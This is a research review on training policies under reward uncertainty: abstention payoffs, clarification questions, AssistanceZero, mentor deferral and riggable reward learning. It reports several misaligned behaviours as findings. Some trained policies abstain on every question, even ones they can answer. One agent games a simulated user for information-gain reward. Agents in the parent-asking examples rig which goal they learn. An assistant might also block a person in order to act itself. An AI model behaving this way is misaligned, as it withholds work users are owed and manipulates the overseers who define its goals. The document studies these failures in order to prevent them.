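In the image experiments, the networks disagreed about the reward function. Research on abstention in language models mostly uses questions with reference answers, so the reward for any given answer is known and the policy is unsure only about which answer is correct.

When a user asks for a summary of a contract, a model may be uncertain whether the notice period is 30 or 60 days, which is uncertainty about the correct answer. It may also be uncertain whether the user cares about the deadlines or the legal risks, and even a perfect reading of the contract would not settle that. The threshold applies in both cases, because p can be the probability that the answer is correct or that the user will be satisfied. But training on questions with reference answers gives the policy practice only with uncertainty about the answer.

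Standard training on such questions gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Both a and c are then zero, so the threshold is zero and a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on difficult mathematics problems with different penalties for wrong answers. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all responses, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34.4%. If a correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses 10, the model trained with the penalty of 10 averages about 0.35 points per problem, and the model trained with no penalty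 averages about −0.25.

Stating the penalty in the prompt worked much less well. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), raising the stated threshold also barely changed how often open models abstained.

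### Stopping an answer partway

A model may discover that a problem is too hard only after starting on it. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) therefore let the model abstain at any token, which they call dynamic abstention. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and a special abstain token earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1. With c = 0, the model stops as soon as the estimated chance of finishing with a right answer falls below the abstain reward.

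With accurate estimates, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing the answer, but it can stop too early. Suppose abstaining earns 0.3 and the current chance of success is 25%, but the next step has a 25% probability of revealing that the chance is 90% and will otherwise reveal that it is about 3%. The rule abstains now and earns 0.3. Taking one more step, and then abstaining only if the chance is about 3%, earns 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45 on average. The rule misses this gain because it compares abstaining with finishing the answer, not with the option of stopping later.

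In the experiments, a small network estimated the chance of success from the language model's internal representation at each token. The researchers trained this network on finished answers labelled right or wrong and left the language model unchanged. They tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, against methods that decide once, either before the answer or at a fixed point during it.

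| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy on the 10% it answered, dynamic abstention | Same, best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 91% | 75% |

At this setting, Phi-3 gives about 6 right answers per 100 problems, compared with 16 if it always answers, so it becomes more reliable but loses most of its right answers. The results support the stopping rule, but they don't show that reinforcement learning can teach a policy to use an abstain token, because the researchers didn't train one that way.

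### The threshold in Abstain-R1

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, did train the policy itself. They used a mixture of answerable questions and questions with missing or contradictory information, such as a request for the value of x² + y in a problem that never defines y. The payoffs depend on the kind of question:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
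| Right answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" and a correct account of what is missing | −1 | 1 |

A separate reward of 1 for following the required format cancels out when every response follows it.

The policy doesn't know which kind of question it has. Let u be the chance that the question is unanswerable, q the chance of a right answer if it is answerable, and g the chance of correctly explaining what is missing if it is not. Answering earns (1 − u)q on average, and abstaining earns u(0.3 + 0.7g) − (1 − u). Abstaining is better when:

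u > (1 + q) / (1.3 + q + 0.7g)

With q = 0.5 and g = 0.8, the policy should abstain if the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds about 64%. If the question is certainly answerable, the policy should never abstain, even when it has no idea of the answer, because a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining loses 1. These payoffs therefore train a model to recognize unanswerable questions, but also to guess when an answerable question is too hard.

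Removing the −1 penalty lowers the threshold in this example to about 37%, so the model should abstain more on both kinds of question, and the table shows that it did. All the trained models started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Model | Right answers, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Correct explanation, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
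| Supervised training only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Abstain-R1 without the penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Most of the increase in abstention came from supervised training on 4,600 examples, and reinforcement learning added 16 percentage points. On unanswerable questions, the small model abstained more reliably than the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Liang and colleagues exclude questions whose meaning is unclear, so their results provide little evidence about doubt over what a user wants.

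### Learned abstention compared with answer selection

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and train a separate model to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026). They gave Qwen3-14B short factual questions and a threshold τ. A right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong answer lost τ and abstaining earned 0, so answering was worthwhile when the probability p of being right exceeded τ.

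For the learned-abstention approach, they trained four variants of the policy with reinforcement learning. For the selection approach, they trained a small adapter on 8,000 of the original model's answers to predict whether a proposed answer was right. They calibrated its predictions on other questions and showed an answer only if the predicted probability that it was right exceeded τ. A simpler filter used the original model's own estimate of whether its answer was right, calibrated in the same way.

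The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used to train the policies. The training questions came from TriviaQA, and NQ-Open is a separate dataset.

| Method | TriviaQA: questions answered | TriviaQA: answers wrong | TriviaQA: average score | NQ-Open: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
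| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Original model's confidence, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | None given | 0 | 0 |

The selector clearly did best on TriviaQA, but on NQ-Open no method beat abstaining every time. The comparisons between the reinforcement learning variants were inconclusive because their ranking changed with the random seed. The selector also needed less computation, with its three training runs taking 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs. These results do not settle whether reinforcement learning can teach abstention well, since each run used only 504 questions and the policies had no supervised training in abstention first.

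Even the trained policies responded only slightly to the stated threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions that the best variant answered fell by about 2 percentage points.

### Policies that always abstain

Training can make a policy abstain on every question, including those it could answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. They set the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know".

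| Payoff for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen-3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite answered about half the questions correctly before training, so at a payoff of 0.3 always abstaining was much better than always answering. But always abstaining may not have been the best policy. The version trained with a payoff of 0 would have scored about 0.32 per question under the 0.3 payoff, compared with 0.30 for always abstaining, though a test set of about 100 questions is too small to establish that difference.

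*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a policy can get stuck abstaining on every question. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 4.5, answering earns an average of 0.45 on an easy question and loses an average of 3.4 on a hard one. The best policy answers only the easy questions. But the model uses many of the same weights for every question, so an update that makes it less willing to answer hard questions can also make it less willing to answer easy ones. At first, such an update still raises the average reward.

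The KL penalty ought to pull the policy back towards the reference model, which answers almost everything. It fails because its pull weakens at the same rate as the reward signal. If P is the probability of answering and v is the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), the gradient for one question is:

P(1 − P) · [gain from answering − β(v − v_ref)]

Here v_ref is the reference model's log-odds of answering, and β is the KL coefficient. When P is 0.001, the first factor shrinks both terms about a thousandfold. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show progress.

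Che and colleagues confirmed this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. On 500 held-out questions that the model could usually answer, the median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten updates. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. The probability stayed at 1 when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast and resumed only after more than 6,000 updates. The researchers built the training mixture so that always answering would lose points. A mixture with more questions the model can answer may avoid the problem.

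Abstention can also peak early and then fall. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments on logic puzzles, a penalty of 10 drove abstention on the easier puzzles to 97% by step 80, but it was back to 10% by step 300. A penalty of 20 made the policy abstain universally and permanently. Developers should therefore track the share of answerable questions that the policy answers, as well as the average reward.

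One remedy, suggested by results in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), is to start with a low payoff for abstaining and raise it as the policy becomes more accurate. The paper studied rewards that pay b for a response nobody checks, such as "I don't know", and r for one that passes a check. If the policy passes the check with probability p, attempting it is worthwhile when pr exceeds b. Attempts never died out in any of the paper's runs that started with pr above b. On a logic task, a model trained first with a reward that favoured attempts, then with one for which pr would have been just below b at the start. The model kept attempting at least 67% of the relevant problems, compared with at most 47% when it trained with the second reward throughout.

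Che and colleagues propose removing the abstain action during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer applies a confidence threshold for abstaining only after training. The reward is a bonus for a right answer plus the Brier score, 1 − (Y − confidence)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With this reward, the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

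The bonus is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model that always answers wrongly and reports zero confidence earns 1, while a calibrated model that is right 30% of the time earns 0.79 on average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B abstained 98.8% of the time after training on mathematics problems with the plain Brier score.

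### Policies that never try abstaining

The opposite failure occurs when a policy abstains too rarely for training to reward it. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, Granite initially abstained on 0.03% of open-ended mathematics questions. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight sampled responses would contain an abstention. After reinforcement learning, the model never abstained, even though 34% of its answers were wrong.

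Raising the penalty for wrong answers may not help. Terven and colleagues point out that when all the sampled responses are answers, changing τ shifts every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes the shift. The policy still learns to prefer right answers to wrong ones, but it gets no information about whether answering was worthwhile.

Jha and colleagues avoided this by first training the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, and wrong answers fell to 26%. Right answers also fell, from 66% without this step to 35%, partly because random replacement also teaches a model to abstain on questions it can answer. The researchers suggest using fewer "I don't know" examples.

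Standard GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which causes a further problem when nearly all responses abstain. If seven of eight responses abstain, the one answer's advantage is about +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Che and colleagues show that the threshold then becomes 50%, even if the developer intended 90%. Leaving out the division avoids this.

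### When the reward model has to score abstentions

In all the language-model experiments above, the developer can fix the payoff for abstaining in advance. For a request such as "help me word this apology", a reward model has to score the answers, and it may not score abstentions accurately. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with uncertainty. Expressing uncertainty in the right answer also cut the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and a policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain.

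If the preference data contain few abstentions, the reward scores for abstaining will also be uncertain. Suppose five reward models score an abstention at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and all five score a mediocre answer at 5. The abstention has the higher mean, 6, but subtracting one standard deviation lowers its score to about 3.2, below the mediocre answer's 5. An uncertainty penalty would therefore train the policy to give the mediocre answer. To avoid this, the developer should assign abstentions a fixed payoff and exempt them from the penalty.

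The payoff for abstaining has to be on the same scale as the scores for answers, but Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point for each prompt arbitrary. Centring the scores makes the problem worse, because it gives the average answer a score of zero even when every answer to the prompt is bad. A better method is to have people compare answers with an abstention and set the abstention's reward to zero for every prompt. An answer then scores above zero only if people usually prefer it to the abstention. Only the answers' scores are now uncertain, and the policy should abstain when every answer has an expected score below zero.

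## Teaching a policy to ask about the reward

Unlike abstaining, asking gives the policy evidence about the reward that it can act on. Asking is worthwhile when the reply improves the policy's choice enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

### The value of an answer

Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information, an idea from the 1960s. Suppose two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, are equally likely, and the policy can take action X or Y.

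| Action | Reward under R₁ | Reward under R₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the policy has to act now, Y is the better choice and earns an average reward of 2. If a person first says which reward function is right, the policy can take X under R₁ and Y under R₂, which earns (10 + 4)/2 = 7 on average. The reply raises the average reward by 5, so asking is better than acting now if the penalty for asking is less than 5.

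For a question with possible replies y, the general formula is:

value of information = E_y[max over a of E(r(a) | y)] − max over a of E(r(a))

*Value of Information* (2026) turns the formula into a rule for conversational agents. The agent calculates the value of each candidate question and subtracts a penalty for asking it. It then asks the question with the highest net value, or acts immediately if no question has a positive net value.

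A reply has no value if it could not change the action. If Y's reward under R₁ were 11 instead of 0, Y would be the better action under both reward functions, and the policy would gain nothing by learning which function was right. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) allows for one other benefit of a reply, which is authorizing an action the agent could not otherwise take.

Asking is less valuable when the replies are unreliable. If the person names the right function 80% of the time, the value of asking in the original example falls from 5 to 2.6. If the person is right less than about 58% of the time, asking has no value because the policy should take Y regardless of the reply.

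Even a policy that isn't risk-averse can benefit from asking, because the plausible rewards differ. In the earlier example of answers A and B, learning which of the five reward models is right is worth 1.4 points on average, because in one case out of five the policy would switch from A, worth −1, to B, worth 6.

Many systems instead ask the question with the highest information gain, meaning the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. Asking for the user's favourite colour, with eight equally likely replies, gains 3 bits. Asking whether R₁ or R₂ is right gains 1 bit, but only this question helps the policy choose between X and Y.

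### A hidden reward that changes every episode

A policy cannot learn to ask if it trains on one fixed reward, even a reward lowered for uncertainty. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average gives X a reward of −10 and Y a reward of 0. If asking carries a penalty of 1, asking and then taking Y earns −1. No reply changes either reward, so the policy learns to take Y immediately.

To make asking useful, the developer draws a new reward function for every episode, hides it from the policy, and uses it to score the episode at the end. The episode must contain evidence about this function, such as a person's replies or actions. The policy also needs a memory, or an explicit belief that assigns a probability to each reward function. In the example, always taking X averages 0 and always taking Y averages 2, while asking first averages 6 after subtracting 1 for the question. A policy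 that asked but did not retain the reply could average at most 1.

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small language model, in such a game. One question was how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. For each conversation, the software drew one interpretation and gave it only to a second language model, which played the user. The assistant could answer directly, cover several interpretations or ask one clarifying question. Its reward was the accuracy of the final answer on a scale of 0 to 100, minus α points for a question and β points for each word of its answer. The prompt stated the values of α and β.

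In any single episode, a correct guess earns more than asking first. Under R₁, taking X immediately earns 10 and asking first earns 9, while under R₂, taking Y immediately earns 4 and asking first earns 3. Training only on the best response from each episode would therefore never reinforce asking. Berant and colleagues avoided this by averaging the reward of each sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering, over all interpretations. They then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed the highest-scoring sequence.

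The table shows how often each model asked a question on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that includes many ambiguous ones.

| Model | Asking costs 0 | Asking costs 2 | Asking costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted only | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted only | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

The trained model asked less as the cost rose, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more. The trained model also adjusted sensibly to costs it had not seen in training, but it often made the wrong choice on individual questions. When raising the cost from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was best, the trained model made the right change only 45% of the time.

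A developer can also create hidden goals by deleting details from complete requests. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant this way, with a simulated user whose patience varies between groups of conversations. Without a patience limit, an assistant has little reason to choose its questions well.

The policy may learn to exploit the simulated user. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that learned to keep asking whether the user wanted to add anything else. The simulated user answered each of these vague questions by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The agent earned a high reward for information gain without learning to ask about anything specific, so the researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training.

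The value of a reply also depends on the policy that receives it. A policy that takes Y whatever the reply gains nothing by asking, so training may stop it from asking before it learns to use the replies. *CLEAT* (2026) estimates the value of asking by running paired conversations from the same point. In one, the agent asks about a chosen detail. In the other, the current policy continues and may ask its own questions. The method repeats these estimates during training because they change as the policy improves. As with abstention, giving the policy some examples to imitate before reinforcement learning may help.

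### Calculating when to ask

A developer can also leave the trained policy unchanged and calculate at run time whether to ask. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, did this for simulated cars and a robot arm. They first trained Q-functions, which estimate the total future reward of each action, on many tasks with known rewards. For the cars, the tasks differed in preferred lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. When the system meets a new person, it repeats four steps:

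1. Update the probability of each task using the person's previous replies.
2. Consider pairs of actions and predict which action in each pair the person would prefer. The prediction uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with Q-values multiplied by a constant in place of rewards.
3. Calculate the value of information for each pair.
4. Ask about the most valuable pair if its value exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, take the action with the highest average Q-value.

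The published formula takes the maximum and the average in the wrong order, which matters for anyone implementing the method. It takes the highest Q-value under each possible task and then averages these values. In the example with X and Y, this gives 7 both before and after asking, so every question appears worthless. The correct calculation averages each action's Q-values across the tasks first and then takes the highest average, which gives 2 before asking and 7 after.

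Myers and colleagues tested the method with 22 people, who answered questions while a simulated car drove on a crowded highway. One comparison method asked whenever the Q-value of the best action was very uncertain, and another asked at random. The ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Method | Questions asked | Repeated questions | Deviation from preferred speed | Rating for asking at important points |
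|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 8.2 | 0 | 7.9% | 5.3 |
| Uncertainty | 10.3 | 8.5 | 14.7% | 4.0 |
| Random | 8.8 | 1.0 | 11.3% | 4.2 |

The uncertainty method mostly repeated itself, probably because its uncertainty stayed high when replies did not resolve it. The value-of-information method also had the best average on the other four ratings, including how well the car drove, but its lead over the uncertainty method was not statistically significant there.

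The calculation evaluates only one question at a time, so it can miss a question that is useful only when combined with a later one. It also assumes that people answer immediately, which is unrealistic in real traffic.

Language models can make a similar calculation without task-specific training. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) had a model list what the user might want and weight each possibility. The system then simulated the user's replies and scored the best action after each one. In simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions. It also asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

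In a separate question-answering test, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. The system then asked fewer questions, since a correction often gives the same information as a reply to a question. This saves effort when mistakes are easy to fix. For an action that cannot be undone, such as deleting files, a correction comes too late, so asking first is more valuable.

### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to infer a hidden goal and act on it. The assistant helps a person build a house in a game modelled on Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The goal in each episode is a house drawn from a dataset, and only the person can see its plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players can place and break blocks, and they share a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one.

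An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but it hardly helped when the plan was hidden. The reward was noisy because it depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and because even a sensible guess about the plan was sometimes wrong. The clearest signal early in training was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues believe that PPO failed because the assistant had to learn from this noisy reward both to predict the plan and to act on its predictions.

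AssistanceZero learns the two skills separately. Its neural network has a memory of the episode and four output heads:

- The policy head proposes the assistant's next action.
- The value head estimates the future reward.
- The goal head gives the probability of each type of block at every position in the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

The goal head's probabilities are the assistant's belief about the reward. During training, the system compares them with the true plan, which gives the goal head a much clearer signal than the reward provides. The system chooses actions using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves. In these simulations, the goal head predicts the rewards and the human-action head predicts the person's responses. Training then adjusts the policy head to imitate the actions the search favoured.

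The table shows results on new houses with a simulated person. The tuned PPO version rewarded the assistant only for its own changes and gave it extra training in placing the correct blocks. The researchers warn that such a reward could encourage an assistant to stop the person from acting so it can take those actions itself.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
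|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, tuned | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the policy head had learned to respond to evidence about the goal. This improves on methods that must recalculate a belief or a policy for every new input.

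The researchers also tested the assistant with real people. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. With the assistant, they needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the rest.

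But the assistant couldn't ask questions. It learned about the plan by watching the person, so the experiment shows that a policy can learn to use evidence about a hidden reward but doesn't show that it will seek such evidence. Laidlaw and colleagues expect that a language model trained in an assistance game would learn to ask, and Berant and colleagues' results support this for simple ambiguities.

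An assistant trained this way depends on an accurate model of the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a wrong model makes a robot impossible to correct. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes. For the shape the person wants, the next block must go on the side. For the other shape, it could go on the side or on top. If the robot assumes the person is ignoring it, it expects the block to go on the side every time for the first shape and half the time for the second.

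Suppose the robot initially assigns a 30% probability to the shape the person wants. A side placement raises this only to 46%, so the robot builds the other shape. If it initially assigns the wrong shape a probability above two thirds, it will build that shape whatever move the person makes. The robot avoids this mistake if it assumes that people choose moves partly to communicate their goal, because a side placement then identifies the shape the person wants.

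### Rewarding an agent for waiting until it has enough evidence

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a more direct way to stop training from rewarding lucky guesses. In one of its tasks, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. After the agent has lifted two of four cups without finding the object, each remaining cup has a 50% chance of hiding it. If the agent guesses now, a reward based on the outcome is 1 or 0, depending on luck.

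RLVB uses the simulator's information about the task to calculate the exact posterior, the probability of each possible answer given the evidence so far. A teacher program plans ahead from this posterior, and the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would take the same action. With two cups left, lifting another gives a reward of about 0, while naming a cup gives about −7.4 even if the guess is correct.

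The researchers trained three small vision-language models and tested each on three sets of tasks. RLVB raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points. Training on outcomes alone lowered it by 1.0 points with GRPO and 5.1 points with PPO. The RLVB agents answered with enough evidence in 51%, 12% and 74% of episodes on the three sets, compared with 8%, 0.4% and 36% before training. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before training, so the improvement came from waiting longer before answering.

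In these tasks, the correct answer is hidden and the reward for finding it is known. A developer could apply the same method to a hidden reward function by calculating the posterior over reward functions after each reply from a simulated user. This requires the probability of each reply under every reward function. The Bradley-Terry formula provides these probabilities when the replies are choices between two actions, but a language model playing the user gives only rough estimates.

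### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that can hand control to a mentor, such as a person, who then chooses the next action. The agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts both observations and rewards. Its uncertainty therefore covers how the world works as well as which outcomes earn reward. At each step, the agent follows this procedure:

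1. Rank the world-models by probability and keep the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fraction β, such as 95%.
2. Find the policy with the highest worst-case value under the models it kept.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculate what the mentor would earn.
4. Hand over control if the mentor's value exceeds the worst-case value plus a random positive amount, or if the worst-case value is zero.

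Suppose the worst-case value is 0.4 and the mentor's estimated value is 0.7. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent hands over control 15% of the time. It hands over control more often when the mentor's advantage is larger.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They assume that the true world-model and the mentor's true policy are among those the agent considers.

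They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, such as a particular kind of accident. For any such event, one of the agent's world-models matches the true world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can rule this model out beforehand. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model in its set, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers. The probability that it never causes the event first is at least:

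1 − (1 − β)/(c · w)

Here w is the initial probability of the true world-model, and c is the initial probability of the model that predicts zero reward, divided by w. If w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.999%. The event must be simple enough for the agent's world-models to detect, but the developer does not have to describe it in advance.

The agent is an ideal that nobody can run in a complex environment, because it has to update the probability of every world-model in a possibly infinite set and then find the policy with the best worst case over the whole future. Cohen and Hutter note that this is feasible only for very simple sets of models. Their performance results also describe only the long run, so they give no upper limit on how many times the agent must defer before it matches the mentor.

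Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, obtain guarantees without calculating a posterior over world-models. They assume that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Even so, they prove that in general an agent must either keep asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that standard algorithms can learn, both the rate of asking and the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's can fall to zero.

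### When the agent can influence the answer

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that receiving an answer cannot lower the agent's expected reward if asking carries no penalty and the answer changes only what the agent knows. The main objection to letting an agent learn its reward while acting is that asking may also change the reward it pursues. The agent can then choose the question or the person most likely to give it an easy goal.

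*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Succeeding as a banker earns a reward of 10, and succeeding as a doctor earns 1. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, a child who maximizes reward asks the mother. The child would still ask her if doing so took 1 off the reward under both goals, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 earned by asking the father.

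Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that limit this kind of manipulation. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the expected reward function it will learn. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent's actions only reveal those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the reverse is not always true.

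An agent can have a reason to change its reward even when the learning process is unriggable. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the flip, it can press a switch that makes it earn the point if its side loses instead. The chance that its reward will favour white is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent presses the switch.

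The researchers tested the career example in a small grid where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose reward was whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her.

| Parents' answers | Type of process | Ordinary agent's behaviour | Ordinary agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
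|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Riggable | Asks the mother, although it already knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Riggable | Asks nobody and pursues the banker's reward | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They always agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

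When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary agent avoids asking because its reward is the average of the two goals until it hears an answer. Without an answer, the 10 points it could earn as a banker count as 5, more than the 1 point it could earn as a doctor.

Training with a hidden reward function is uninfluenceable if the simulator draws the function before the episode and scores the result with it, whatever the simulated person says. Suppose R₂ is right and the policy persuades the person to name R₁. Taking X then loses 10 points, so the policy has no incentive to persuade. If the developer instead scored the episode by the function the person named, the policy would get 10 points for taking X, compared with 4 for learning the truth and taking Y. The incentive to persuade can return if the developer continues training on real users' replies or ratings, because a hidden function no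 longer provides the score.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. A developer could, for example, define the reward as what a person would have written down if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still influence what the person actually writes, but this does not change its reward. The developer must specify in advance what counts as asking and whose answer matters, which is hard to do outside a small grid. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs, so a developer who wants to keep correcting the reward may have to accept some risk of manipulation.

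## Testing whether the deployed policy still responds to reward uncertainty

Unlike a policy that makes queries about the reward, a policy trained with an uncertainty penalty does not have to respond to evidence while in use. There is a simple argument that it may retain no information about the uncertainty.

### Equal scores from different causes

Suppose answer A has a mean reward of 7 and a variance of 16, while answer B is certainly worth 6. With λ = 1/16, the variance rule of Coste and colleagues lowers A's reward to 7 − 16/16 = 6, the same as B's. The ideal policy then multiplies the reference model's probabilities for A and B by the same factor, so if the reference model writes the two answers equally often, the trained policy does too. Training would have produced the same policy if A had certainly been worth 6, so nobody could tell from the policy's probabilities which answer was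 uncertain.

This argument applies to any rule that reduces an answer's plausible rewards to one number, including the entropic formula of Hahami and colleagues.

However, the argument considers one prompt at a time, while a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose the reward models disagree about every answer that recommends a dose of a drug. The penalty lowers the reward for these answers, so the policy may learn to avoid recommending doses, even for drugs that never appeared in training. It would have learned to avoid a kind of answer without learning to recognize uncertainty, so it would still avoid these recommendations if new evidence showed that people wanted them.

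If deployment brings neither new situations nor new evidence about the reward, a policy that estimated the reward uncertainty again would make the same choices as one that didn't, because training has already taken that uncertainty into account for every input.

### Three possible outcomes

A policy trained with an uncertainty penalty may avoid answers with uncertain rewards only on familiar inputs, or it may also avoid them on new inputs where the reward model would be uncertain. It may also be uncertainty-sensitive, meaning that its behaviour changes when only the evidence about the reward changes. Different training methods could lead to each outcome.

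| Behaviour of the trained policy | Training that could produce it |
|---|---|
| Avoids uncertain answers on familiar inputs | An uncertainty penalty, or training against the worst plausible reward functions |
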